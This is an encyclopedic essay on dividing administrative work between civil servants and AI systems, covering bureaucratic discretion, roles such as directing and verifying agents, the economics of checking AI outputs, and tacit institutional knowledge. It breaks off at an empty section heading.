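# Human–AI Co-working in Public Bureaucracies: Dividing, Directing and Verifying the Work

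## What bureaucracies do, and the roles people can take beside AI

Human–AI co-working in public bureaucracies is the sharing of administrative work between civil servants and AI systems. Government agencies now give these systems work that officials used to do, including sorting replies to public consultations, drafting letters, processing claims and, most recently, carrying out whole sequences of steps in a case. An official who once read a file and decided the case might now set the rules for how a machine reads it, check the result, or see only the cases the machine could not settle. Judging this change requires some knowledge of what these agencies are for and how earlier computers changed them.

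### Rules, files and two purposes

The standard description of bureaucracy comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, writing in the early twentieth century (reprinted in Hurst 2019, *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology*). In his account, rules fix the duties and powers of each office. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and citizens can appeal decisions upwards. Officials have expert training, work from the office's written files, and follow general rules that anyone with the training can learn. Weber added that an agency with authority over a matter may regulate it only through general rules, not by a fresh command for each case. He contrasted this with older forms of rule, in which a ruler granted privileges and favours person by person. Two people claiming a benefit in the same circumstances should therefore get the same answer, and there is a written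 record if they don't.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, describes bureaucracy in terms of information. No agency can deal with the full detail of millions of lives, so it compresses them into categories that officials can compare and count, which loses some of the detail. The essay treats AI models as another technology for compressing information, with the particular weakness that training them to do well on average means accepting worse results in rare situations.

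Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, give bureaucracies two purposes. The first is to carry out the laws that an elected legislature passes, faithfully enough for the public to trust the result. The second is stewardship, which means maintaining long-term stability for the public and for government itself, beyond the next election. These purposes can conflict. A system that puts a new law into effect everywhere overnight serves the first very well, but some of the slowness of officials, and some of the variety among them, keeps a state stable. Schmitz and Bryson draw here on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who holds that officials with different moral outlooks correct and complement one another. Software that handles every case with the same disposition would reduce that variety. Schmitz and Bryson also argue that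 both purposes depend on people who can answer for what they do. Their account is theoretical and doesn't measure how much variety an agency needs, but it explains why speed and accuracy aren't the only things to consider when an agency hands work to AI.

### Discretion, and where it went

No set of rules covers every case. In an invented example, a cleaner called Anna claims a housing benefit for people whose "normal earnings" are below £350 a week. Her last five weekly payslips show £320, £310, £540, £300 and £330. The average is £360, so she doesn't qualify. But in the £540 week she was covering for a sick colleague. Without that week, the average is £315 and she qualifies. The law does not define "normal", so somebody has to decide whether to count that week.

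Discretion is an official's freedom to choose among lawful courses of action in a case. Goldsmith and Yang (2025) explain in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* that the more officials tailor decisions to circumstances, the harder it becomes for an auditor to hold them all to one standard. In 1980, the American political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the name "street-level bureaucrats" to public employees who deal directly with citizens and have considerable discretion. He argued that their decisions "effectively become the public policies they carry out". For example, if the staff in Anna's office usually ignore overtime weeks, then ignoring them is the policy, even if the minister believes otherwise.

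Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced how computers changed this power in the Netherlands. Officials at the Dutch student-grants department once knew most of their applicants and judged them individually. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A department head saw a student drive up in a car and concluded that the student could pay for his own studies.

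The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. But automating one step forced it to standardise the steps before it. A printed decision with set categories needs an assessment that yields those categories, and that assessment needs data in a set form. By the early 1980s the grants officer could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision. From 1986 clerks typed in the forms, the computer produced the decisions, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. Ten years later, applicants were beginning to enter their own data, so the clerks' typing was disappearing too.

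Bovens and Zouridis named the stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy:

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part played by computers | Supporting | Leading | Decisive |
| Human involvement in single cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Backbone of the organisation | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion left to those applying the law | Ample | Little | None |

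Dutch officials also lost discretion over speeding fines. Until 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could lower the fine if a road sign had been missing. Then cameras and a central collection agency took over, with a fixed fine for each offence, and a missing sign no longer reduced the amount.

The discretion passed to the people who turned the statute into code, because they had to decide what its vague terms meant. The designers of the student-grant system wrote one reading of the travel-expenses rules into the software, and an administrative court rejected it. A programmer who defines "normal earnings" as the mean of the last five payslips refuses Anna, and everyone like her, without meeting any of them. A caseworker can make an allowance on the day, but a rule in the software, as *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*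 (2026) points out, can be relaxed only when someone redesigns the system.

Bureaucracies have already been through one shift from doing the work to directing it, and the people who had done the work were not the ones who came to direct it. Bovens and Zouridis describe hundreds of case managers disappearing while system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts took over their pivotal role. AI may likewise fail to turn caseworkers into supervisors of machines.

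It is less clear how far this account generalises. Bovens and Zouridis illustrated it with two cases and confined their claim to "decision-making factories", agencies that process thousands of individual cases under a legal framework. Laws with an if/then structure suit automation much better than laws that list interests for an official to weigh. Later figures support the claim for these agencies. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report in *Automated Discretion* that computers made 77% of Dutch child-benefit decisions in 2014 and settled about 90% of the 11 million annual tax returns. Civil servants handled the rest, for instance because the software had flagged possible fraud or because a child was born abroad and the data were missing. *Automated Discretion* also cites a 2007 finding by Jorna and Wagenaar that officials in such agencies kept some freedom of choice, but that it was hidden.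 Where staff still enter the data, they can slant what they enter.

### From written rules to agents

The Dutch computers applied rules that people had written, but much of what agencies now call AI works differently. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts public-sector systems into five technical classes, which reduce to four for the purpose of dividing labour.

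The Dutch software is rule-based, as is Florida's ACCESS platform for benefit eligibility. Such systems usually fail because somebody coded a rule wrongly. Predictive scoring systems instead derive their rules from past records. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Pennsylvania, uses a statistical formula to score a child's risk of abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. Experts can inspect that formula, but some other scoring systems are too complex for anyone to inspect this way.

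An AI assistant uses a general-purpose language model, usually trained by an outside company, to answer questions or draft text when an official asks. The official then takes the next step. An assistant's answers can be fluent but wrong. New York City's MyCity chatbot, built on such models to advise business owners, wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. An AI agent, which may use the same model as an assistant, pursues a goal through several steps, using tools or records, without a person ordering each step. Estonia is rebuilding its Bürokratt chatbot in this direction, so that it can query government data on its own to deal with a citizen's question.

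These distinctions matter when interpreting the evidence. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 prominent papers on AI in government and judged that 41% drew broader conclusions than the systems they studied could support. Applying a finding about officials and risk scores to AI agents requires further argument.

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) observe that earlier automation moved discretion into the design of systems, whereas an agent told to "have a look at the proposals" exercises discretion while handling the case. They put ten language models into simulated public-service workplaces, such as a city's participatory budget and a hospital's ward planning, with records and pending decisions. Under open-ended prompts, agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When asked to summarize the files, they produced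 something in 86.0% of runs, but had read the records in only half of those. Most of the models were small or already superseded, so the percentages are probably a poor guide to the best current agents. The agents' sensitivity to wording is the more interesting result, because an official will have to write their instructions.

By late 2026 the best agents can finish without help a good share of the work that would take a skilled person several hours. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its coding agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, double the share in March. The estimates varied by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Casework differs from these tasks. METR,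 which tracks how long a task agents can complete, cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and standards of success less clear than those of software tests.

### One claim, five roles

A person's role beside an AI agent depends on design choices as well as on the agent's capability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, note that a designer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. They grade agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. This scale suits someone who sends an agent off to research a report better than it suits a benefits office. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarizes the approver as someone who has to step in only when the agent hits a blocker it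 cannot resolve. An official who must approve every decision has a different job and a much larger workload. A more useful division for public agencies separates doing the work, doing it with help, directing, verifying every output, and handling exceptions or auditing samples.

In the first case, an official, Peter, does the work himself. He opens Anna's file, notices a payslip for £540 among four for little more than £300, and rings her employer. He decides that the £540 week was not normal and awards the benefit. He is also accountable for the decision, because his name is on it and his superior can ask him to explain it.

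Suppose Peter now has an AI assistant and asks it to summarise the payslips and draft a letter. The assistant goes through the file, and Peter reads the summary and perhaps the file as well. He still makes the decision and is responsible for it. But if the summary gives only "average weekly earnings: £360", he never learns that there was a question about the figure, and he is responsible for a choice he did not know he was making.

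In the directing role, Peter (or more likely someone in a policy unit) writes the agent's instructions: average the last five payslips, leave out one-off overtime if the employer confirms it, and write to the claimant if a payslip is missing. The agent reads the file, contacts the employer and applies the instructions. No official needs to open Anna's file. The director has decided how to handle claims like hers, and the agent decides whatever the instructions leave open, which is nearly everything if the instructions are only "establish normal earnings". The director can answer for the instructions but hardly for a file he has never seen, so the agency answers for the decision on Anna's claim. Directing may also continue while the agent works. Fortune (2026) reported in September that, at OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least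 one human intervention.

Verifying every output puts a human in the loop, which means a person must review or approve each result before it takes effect. The agent reads the file and proposes a refusal at £360, but nothing goes to Anna until Peter approves. He reads the proposal and as much of the file as he has time for. He formally makes the decision and is accountable for it, but whether he decides in any fuller sense depends on whether he would notice the overtime. The Dutch grants officers of the early 1980s also had the final say, but in practice they just pressed a button. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* raises the same concern about reviewers in welfare offices, who may lend legitimacy to an output instead of correcting it.

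Under exception handling, Peter sees only the claims that the system cannot settle or has flagged. Under a sample audit, he checks perhaps one decision in fifty, soon after it takes effect. Anna's claim has five legible payslips and a clean average, so there is nothing to flag. The agent refuses it, and unless it is in the sample, no official looks at it before she complains. Peter is responsible for the exceptions he decides and, as an auditor, for the care he takes over the sample. The agency is responsible for everything else, including the choice of flags, which determines whose claims go to a person.

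Real offices will mix these roles, because somebody has to direct any agent whose outputs Peter verifies. The roles are not ordered from worst to best, since each way of saving Peter's time also removes some of his chances to notice the £540. Two questions need evidence. The first is whether officials are in fact moving along this scale, or whether the work is shifting while they stay in the same roles, as in the Dutch grants office. The second is whether each role works as intended in practice. This depends on whether an agent keeps to the director's instruction, whether a verifier with a full queue catches the unusual payslip, and whether the claims that need a person reach one.

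## Theory: which tasks go to machines and which stay with people

An office choosing among these roles for Peter would want to know what he and an AI agent each do well. The agent reads faster, can recall any paragraph of the regulations, and applies them in much the same way throughout the week. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) cites a 2024 estimate that AI models process information 10 to 100 times faster than people. It also points out that an expert can use her knowledge only during her own working hours, whereas an organisation can run as many copies of a model as its computing power allows.

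Human judgement is less consistent. Van Rooy (2024), in *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, writes that policymakers may favour the first option they see or overrate whatever resembles a recent event. An official who uncovered a fraud yesterday may judge an unusual payslip more harshly today. According to Van Rooy, machines struggle instead with new and changing situations in which information is missing.

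That contrast is now partly out of date. The agents that carry out research tasks at OpenAI are doing more than routine work. Their knowledge of context has improved less evenly, because it depends on the information they can access as well as on their ability. Suppose Anna's employer always pays extra in flu season and everyone in the local office knows it. An agent could use that fact as well as Peter could, but only if someone told it or let it phone the employer.

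Negotiation depends only partly on capability. An agent can draft an offer and answer a counter-offer, but a builder in dispute with a council wants to deal with someone who can commit the council, and the agent can do that only if the council authorises it. Answerability depends even less on capability. Goldsmith and Yang describe accountability as a duty to explain and justify one's actions to somebody with the power to question and judge them. An agent can explain a refusal, perhaps more clearly than Peter would, but however good the model is, his superior can't discipline it and it has no career to lose.

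### Comparative advantage

Even an agent that was better than Peter at everything might leave him with work to do. Economists explain this by comparative advantage, which depends on how much of one task each has to give up to do another. In this invented example, the agent is faster at both kinds of claim.

| Claims per hour | Routine | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 60 | 3 |
| Peter | 4 | 2 |

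In the time it takes each of them to settle one disputed claim, the agent could settle 20 routine claims and Peter only two. Suppose each has one hour, and the office must settle two disputed claims. If Peter takes them, the agent can settle 60 routine claims. If the agent takes them, it needs 40 minutes and has time for only 20 routine claims, and Peter settles four more, for a total of 24. Peter should therefore do the disputed claims, even though the agent is better at them.

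This argument holds only if the agent's time is scarce. Ide and Talamàs assume there is more work than people and machines can do, so everyone in their model stays employed. When they drop this assumption in an extension, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI loses their job, while the most knowledgeable people work on the problems it cannot solve.

A benefits office may be closer to the extension, because it can't find more claimants once it has cleared the queue. If 60 routine and two disputed claims are all the work there is, a second copy of the agent can settle the disputed ones in 40 minutes, and Peter keeps them only if an hour of his time costs less than 40 minutes of computing. Agencies with long backlogs, or with inspections and home visits they have neglected for years, have more work to take on. Comparative advantage is therefore a weak guarantee of work for officials, and it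 doesn't guarantee their present wages.

### If AI takes the lower tier, or the upper one

Offices already divide work between people of different ability. In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, Garicano (2000) explained why they often do so through a hierarchy. It is hard to find out in advance who can solve a given problem, so workers at the bottom learn to solve the common, easy problems and pass the rest up to specialists, who then spend no time on routine cases.

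Ide and Talamàs use a simple version of this model. Each problem has a difficulty between 0 and 1, and a worker with knowledge z solves every problem easier than z. Each request for help takes a fraction h of the time a case takes. One specialist can support 1/(h × (1 − z)) workers. If clerks can settle 80% of claims themselves and each referral takes half as long as a case, a specialist can support ten clerks. If the clerks learn enough to settle 90%, the specialist can support twenty.

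If an AI agent has about as much knowledge as a clerk, routine work becomes cheap, demand rises for specialists to handle the cases that agents refer to them, and the best clerks become specialists. The remaining clerks are worse off because the most knowledgeable specialists now support the agents, and less knowledgeable ones help the clerks. An agent with a specialist's knowledge has the opposite effect. Expert help becomes cheap, and the least knowledgeable specialists move down into routine work. AI would therefore free officials for higher judgement only if it is fairly basic. Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that can only give advice, which is close to an AI assistant. It benefits the least knowledgeable workers most, but total output is lower than with agents that can do the work themselves.

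Garicano's arrangement relies on the lower tier noticing when it is stuck. A clerk usually knows when she can't settle a claim, but the agent that refused Anna had no such warning. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds this difficulty to the model. Its AI gives wrong answers that look right to anyone without expertise in the subject, so workers have to check every answer. The automated work returns to them as checking, which Xu and colleagues call a "validation tax".

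Checking and correcting AI output can use up much of the staff time that automation saves. Suppose that AI takes over 60% of cases, checking a case takes half as long as doing it, one output in ten is wrong, and a correction takes 80% of the normal time for a case. The other 40% of cases need as much work as before. Checking adds 30% of the original workload and corrections add about 5%, so automating 60% of cases saves only about a quarter of the staff time.

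The people who remain also need to know more. In the model, a worker can check only what she could have solved herself, so firms hire fewer but more knowledgeable juniors. Xu and colleagues find this prediction consistent with falling junior employment at firms that adopt generative AI, though other causes could produce the same figures. By contrast, AI that does specialists' work lowers the knowledge that juniors need, because help becomes easier to get.

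In their model, Xu and colleagues make the generous assumptions that checking removes the effect of every error and that a firm can hire people with exactly the knowledge it wants. A civil service with fixed grades and pay scales would find such hiring hard.

All of these models rank people and machines on a single scale of knowledge. *The Turing Valley* (2024) instead assumes that an AI may solve problems that a person cannot, and the reverse, so neither ranks above the other. One can try each problem first and refer its failures to the other, which saves the other's time, and together they may solve some problems that neither could solve alone. This seems a better description of Peter and an agent that knows every regulation but has never met an employer. It also means that an office can't decide which of them should try a problem first just by asking which is cleverer.

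### Complexity, uncertainty and artificial discretion

Economic models of this kind explain little about what sort of judgement a case requires. Bullock addressed that question in a 2019 essay, *Artificial Intelligence, Discretion, and Bureaucracy*, which Université Laval's *L'intelligence artificielle dans l'administration publique* summarises in French. He argued that how well a task suits machine discretion depends on its complexity and uncertainty. Complexity is roughly how much cases depart from a routine, and uncertainty is how hard it is to know the right answer. Renewing a parking permit is low on both and suits a machine, whereas deciding whether to take a child into care is high on both and should stay with a person.

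Tasks that are high on only complexity or only uncertainty are harder to place. The tax return of a company with forty subsidiaries is complex, but the law mostly determines the answer, and a good AI agent might do better than a tired inspector. Predicting whether a man who has missed three appointments will attend the fourth is simple but uncertain. Better models have probably done more to help machines handle complexity than to reduce uncertainty, because reading a file more skilfully doesn't supply facts that are missing from it. If so, uncertainty is now the more useful part of Bullock's test.

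In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019) introduced the term "artificial discretion" for what machines do in such cases. They define discretion as carrying out tasks that require non-trivial decisions, so software exercises it whenever it performs such a task, whether or not anyone intended it to. They compare artificial and human discretion across tasks that are more or less specific and settings that are more or less complex, using the criteria of effectiveness, efficiency, equity, manageability and political feasibility. An agent that settles claims quickly and accurately could do well on effectiveness and efficiency but fail on equity if its few errors fell mostly on people with irregular hours.

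Drawing on both works, Goldsmith and Yang argue that AI tends to reduce discretion in routine activities but can support it in complex cases. One of their examples is SALER, a system in the Spanish region of Valencia that looks for financial irregularities in public procurement. The software raises alerts, and civil servants decide what each one means and may override it. This kind of division is easier to accept because a mistaken alert only leads an official to take a look. A missed irregularity is harder to notice because there is no alert to review.

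### Three predictions about officials

If AI makes errors that only a knowledgeable person can recognise, officials should increasingly direct AI systems and check what they produce. Xu and colleagues expect knowledge work to shift from execution to oversight in this way. For that to happen, errors must stay serious enough to be worth finding, and checking a case must take noticeably less time than doing it. The office must also keep people who can do the cases themselves, which may become difficult once they stop doing them.

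Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025), in *The Agentic State*, a white paper from the Global Government Technology Centre Berlin, foresee much less checking, with back-office agents that "escalate only edge cases". An agency might tell its agents to approve 90% of construction permits within ten days while enforcing zoning and climate standards, or to process routine benefit claims with over 97% accuracy. Civil servants would handle the exceptions, oversee high-value decisions, and set the measures by which the agents work. Ilves and colleagues also ask whether agencies should sometimes have to justify insisting on human review, since it can be a wasteful reflex.

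This prediction assumes that agents will recognise their own edge cases and that targets will capture what the agency wants, and neither assumption is safe. An agent that met the 97% target on a million claims could still decide 30,000 wrongly, and no person would review the errors that looked routine. Ilves and colleagues acknowledge that they are relatively optimistic about reliability, and that even the most digitally advanced administrations are only beginning to experiment. *The Agentic State* is better read as a design proposal than as a forecast based on experience.

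In *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2025) argue that people are necessary because it is hard to seize discretion spread over thousands of officials. Their argument is about power rather than efficiency. In their account, a new president's orders often have no real effect until they change what civil servants do, and the number and continuity of these officials "act as ballast that resists institutional change". If AI agents replaced them, a leader could redirect a welfare programme to favour one group by changing a single prompt.

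Officials can also resist an elected government with a good mandate, and Schneier and Sanders concede that AI could let new leaders carry out voters' wishes quickly. How much resistance a state needs is a political question that they don't try to answer. But the argument for ballast holds however accurate the agents become, unlike the case for verifying outputs. Verification can also be the wrong protection. If the instruction has changed and Peter's job is to check that each decision follows it, he is helping to enforce the change. To act as ballast, he needs the right to question the instruction itself, or the agency needs a procedure that slows changes to it.

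### When a check pays

The disagreement between verifying everything and escalating only edge cases is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that an agent gets a share e of its outputs wrong, and that each error that takes effect does harm L, in pounds. Without checks, the expected cost of errors is e × L per output. A check costs v and catches a share d of the errors. Each error caught costs r to repair, and the rest still do their harm. With checks, the expected cost per output is

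v + (e × d × r) + (e × (1 − d) × L).

This is smaller than e × L, and so the check pays, when

v < e × d × (L − r).

Suppose, for illustration, that a check costs £2 and catches 60% of errors, and that an error costs £200 if it takes effect but £20 to repair if caught. If the agent is wrong 5% of the time, each check is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × £180, or £5.40, and the agency should check everything. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, each check is worth £1.08, less than its £2 cost. The break-even error rate is about 1.9%.

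A more accurate agent therefore weakens the financial case for checking every output. When the agent is wrong on 1% of claims, checking 100,000 claims costs £200,000 and saves £108,000. If the agency stops checking, 1,000 wrong decisions take effect, 600 of which checkers would have stopped. But when the old agent was wrong on 5% of claims, 2,000 errors got past the checkers. Claimants as a group are better off with the new agent and no checks than with the old agent and full checks, which makes dropping the checks easy to defend.

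The agency can also check selectively. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 claims include an unusual payslip, like Anna's, and that 800 of the 1,000 errors are among them. The error rate in that group is 8%, and a check there is worth £8.64, compared with 24p in the remaining claims. Checking only the 10,000 costs £20,000 and catches 480 errors. This is the best argument for exception handling, but it applies only to kinds of error that someone has thought to flag.

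Checking may become more expensive as agents improve. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the cost of automating work will fall while the cost of verifying it rises, because it takes longer to find out whether longer tasks went well and the experts who can judge them are scarce. In the formula, e falls as v rises, and both changes favour leaving outputs unchecked.

### The checker's own calculation

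So far the agency has decided how much to check, but in practice Peter decides how hard to look. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who makes that choice himself. His gain from checking follows the same formula: the AI's error rate, times his chance of spotting an error, times what he gains by correcting it, minus the effort. But he weighs his own costs, not the agency's. Suppose Peter feels only a quarter of the £200 harm but all of the £20 repair. At an error rate of 5%, a check is then worth 90p to him before effort, and he skips it, although it is worth £5.40 to the agency.

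Huang and colleagues also show that the change can be abrupt. A very small difference in a worker's ability to verify can make him switch from checking the AI's work to accepting it unread. The workers in their model are fully rational and have no automation bias, so checking could suddenly stop even in an office whose staff are conscientious and don't overestimate AI.

Paying people to be accurate doesn't solve this, because someone who approves everything is nearly always right when the AI is. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, which covers research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, calls this the "Human-AI Contracting Paradox". *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general version. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/e, where e is the AI's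 error rate. Cutting errors from 5% to 1% multiplies that minimum by five. More sophisticated pay schemes that reward only accuracy slow this growth but can't stop it.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a small share of tasks and paying a bonus for each one the checker corrects. The checker's effort then depends on the number of planted errors and the size of the bonus, however rare real errors are. Civil servants seldom earn bonuses per case, but managers could use the results in appraisals instead. The planted errors would have to be indistinguishable from real ones, and the office would have to make sure that none reached a claimant.

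Maintaining workers' skill presents a similar problem. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models workers who learn from the AI's failures and forget when they rely on it. In this model, the share of cases that people must work themselves to keep their skill rises as the AI improves. If learning and forgetting happen at equal rates, that share is 1/(1 + e), where e is the AI's failure rate. It is 95% when the AI fails 5% of the time and 99% when it fails 1% of the time. The exact figures depend on the assumed rates, and a 99% share would be impractical because the AI would handle only one case in a hundred. The share still rises as the AI improves even if people also learn from checking correct outputs, provided they learn less from those than from failures.

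### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that checkers never make a correct output wrong. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) gives a rule for yes-or-no decisions that accounts for such mistakes: whoever has the highest ratio of errors corrected to errors introduced should make the final decision. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a checker who catches 60% of the errors corrects six per thousand outputs. If the checker also wrongly overturns six in every thousand correct outputs, the total number of errors barely falls.

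*An Economy of AI Agents* raises the possibility that AI errors are more correlated than human ones. Twenty officials will misread "normal earnings" in different ways, and some of their mistakes will cancel out, but a single agent, like the Dutch student-grant software, may apply one misreading to everybody. A thousand identical wrong refusals can do more harm than a thousand scattered ones, for instance by emptying a town's food bank, so L is not a fixed amount per error. However, a sample audit that finds one of these errors may reveal them all, in which case that check is worth far more than the formula implies.

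The formula counts only the errors that a check catches, but checks also deter carelessness and fraud. A supplier who knows that officials will examine the outputs has reason to test the system properly, and a claimant thinking of forging a payslip may decide not to. The agency also needs checks to measure e, the agent's error rate. An office that stops checking because its agent is wrong only 1% of the time won't find out when a change in the law makes it wrong 6% of the time.

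The calculation accounts poorly for rights. The agency can understate L by counting only the costs to its own budget, where a refused claimant who never appeals costs nothing. Even if L included every cost, the calculation would still assume that enough savings elsewhere can justify an injustice to Anna. Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion*, argues that some decisions must remain under human control because fairness, equity or rights are at stake, and that systems which govern by statistical regularities weaken a citizen's claim to individual consideration. On this view, an agency owes Anna a person's attention even when a check is worth £1.08.

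Legitimacy is a separate issue, because it concerns whether people accept a decision as the state's own. Ilves and colleagues are impatient with human review, but they leave open when an agent's output becomes a legitimate public act. Peter's signature might supply that legitimacy with little effort, but it would mislead the public if he signed without reading the output.

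## Theory: unwritten institutional knowledge and how it may move

Peter is more likely to help by reading Anna's file if he knows something that isn't in it, such as her employer's habit of paying extra in flu season. People often expect officials to stay in charge of AI systems because they have this kind of knowledge. But officials also pass it on, record it, and take it with them when they leave, so a division of labour that depends on it may not last.

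### Kinds of unwritten knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use in their work but have not written down and often cannot fully state. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), explains how this is possible. A cyclist attends to the road and keeps his balance through many small movements that he cannot describe. If he attended only to the movements, he couldn't ride. Polanyi thought diagnosis worked the same way. Medical students can learn symptoms from a textbook, but the knowledge is useless until they learn to apply it at the bedside.

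An experienced caseworker may feel sure that a payslip is a forgery before he can say what is wrong with it. Someone else might later work out that the spacing of the figures gave it away. Polanyi accepted that analysis can recover some elements of a skill, though he held that a learner must still discover how to combine them. Even when the person who has the skill cannot explain it, another person or a machine may be able to find the pattern.

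Much of what an office leaves unwritten is what the sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, calls "relational tacit knowledge", which is tacit for no deep reason. The people who have it may not realise that anyone else needs it, or they may be keeping it secret. Collins groups these cases together, but an agency that wants an AI system to have the knowledge faces a different obstacle in each.

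| | Example from Peter's office | What it would take to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill that people cannot state | Peter senses that a payslip is a forgery | Many examples of forged and genuine payslips |
| Knowledge nobody has written down | Anna's employer pays extra in flu season | Someone to ask, and a few minutes' typing |
| Knowledge kept off the record | The manager reverses any refusal that reaches the local paper | A reason for people to disclose it |

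Collins also describes collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a group. In his example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how imperfect a loaf may be depends on shared standards. Officials rely on something similar when they decide whether an excuse for missing a deadline is "reasonable". Collins thought that nobody could make such knowledge explicit in the foreseeable future. That prediction now looks less secure than his classification, because large language models, which came after he wrote, learn from an enormous record of how people use words like "reasonable".

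The political scientist James C. Scott, who wrote about states that simplify a society in order to govern it, used the Greek word "metis" for the practical knowledge people gain from experience of a particular place or activity. *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), an essay on his work, quotes his case for "the indispensable role of practical knowledge, informal processes, and improvisation". Metis is more local than the skills in Polanyi's examples. A caseworker who understands how earnings rise and fall in a fishing port would have to learn a new pattern in a university town. Metis also helps to explain why working to rule is an effective form of industrial action. Staff who do exactly what the manual requires and no more can bring an office close to a standstill, because the manual does not fully describe the work.

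### What an agency remembers

Institutional memory is what an organisation retains about past decisions and the reasons for them, in files, routines and people. Corbett, Grube and colleagues (2017), in *Singular Memory or Institutional Memories*, contrast "static" memory (files and procedures) with "dynamic" memory (the stories people tell and revise about what happened). They interviewed 40 people about four policies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand.

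Five New Zealand justice agencies kept careful written records of their joint work, yet new arrivals still learned how things ran by watching their colleagues. In the Australian state of Victoria, compulsory smart electricity meters led to higher bills and protests. The auditor-general's critical reports are on file, but people remember the policy mainly as a failure, and other Australian states use it as an example of what not to do. In Britain, government and industry funded the Zero Carbon Hub to prepare for a rule that new homes should be zero-carbon. The government dropped the policy in 2015, a year before it was due to take effect, and the Hub's directors continued much of the work in a new company. A former senior civil servant told researchers that ambitious officials pride themselves on learning an area and then quickly moving on. As a result, the people who remembered the policy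 longest were outside the civil service.

An AI system with access to every file would get the static memory but miss much of the rest, some of which belongs to people the agency doesn't employ. These interviews show where people believe the knowledge is, but they don't measure whether it improved decisions. It may sometimes make them worse. One official warned against rejecting an idea merely because it had failed ten years earlier. A newcomer who hasn't heard about the failure, or an AI agent, might suggest trying the idea again now that conditions have changed.

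### Does tacit knowledge keep people in charge?

The argument that people must direct AI systems and verify what they produce has three premises: administrative work depends on tacit knowledge, AI systems lack this knowledge, and they cannot easily acquire it.

Policy work is a good example of dependence on unwritten knowledge. According to *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, an official who wants to get a policy through Whitehall has to know which ministers and officials are really making the decision and what they think. Someone trying to make hospitals more efficient needs to know which parts of the system people are currently gaming, and how.

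Routine benefit decisions fit it less well. The Dutch computers settled most child-benefit claims using only rules and data that people had already made explicit. Those decisions may have needed little tacit knowledge, or the agency may have done without it and few people noticed, because a family misjudged under the rules looks like any other in the statistics. An agency can always reduce its dependence on tacit knowledge by accepting cruder decisions.

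The claim that AI lacks such knowledge was more convincing when programmers had to write every rule. They couldn't write a rule that nobody could state, a limit on automation that the economist David Autor called "Polanyi's paradox" in 2014. Machine learning avoids part of this limit because a system can adjust itself until its output resembles examples of good work, without anyone having to state what makes them good.

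Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant was trained on the chats of successful workers and suggested replies that workers could use, edit or ignore. On average, workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. The less skilled and less experienced resolved 30% more, and those with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as unaided colleagues with more than six. Less skilled workers also began to write more like skilled ones, which suggests that the assistant was spreading unwritten practices. The most skilled workers gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

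A randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba had similar results. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that support workers with an AI assistant finished chats faster and received higher customer ratings, and that ratings improved most for the workers who had previously been rated lowest.

Customer support is an easy setting for this kind of learning. Nearly everything a skilled worker does appears in the transcript, many chats resemble one another, and the company soon knows whether the customer was satisfied. Peter's phone call to Anna's employer may leave no trace, and the agency may not learn that a refusal was wrong until a tribunal hears the appeal a year later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also note that the assistant might offer no suggestion on topics with too few past chats, a problem an agency faces whenever the law changes.

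An unwritten fact, such as the employer's flu-season pay, is different from a skill. The regulations don't contain it, but an AI system with several years of payslips from everyone who worked for that employer might find the pattern without help. It would then have more information about the employer than the local office does.

### Getting knowledge onto the record

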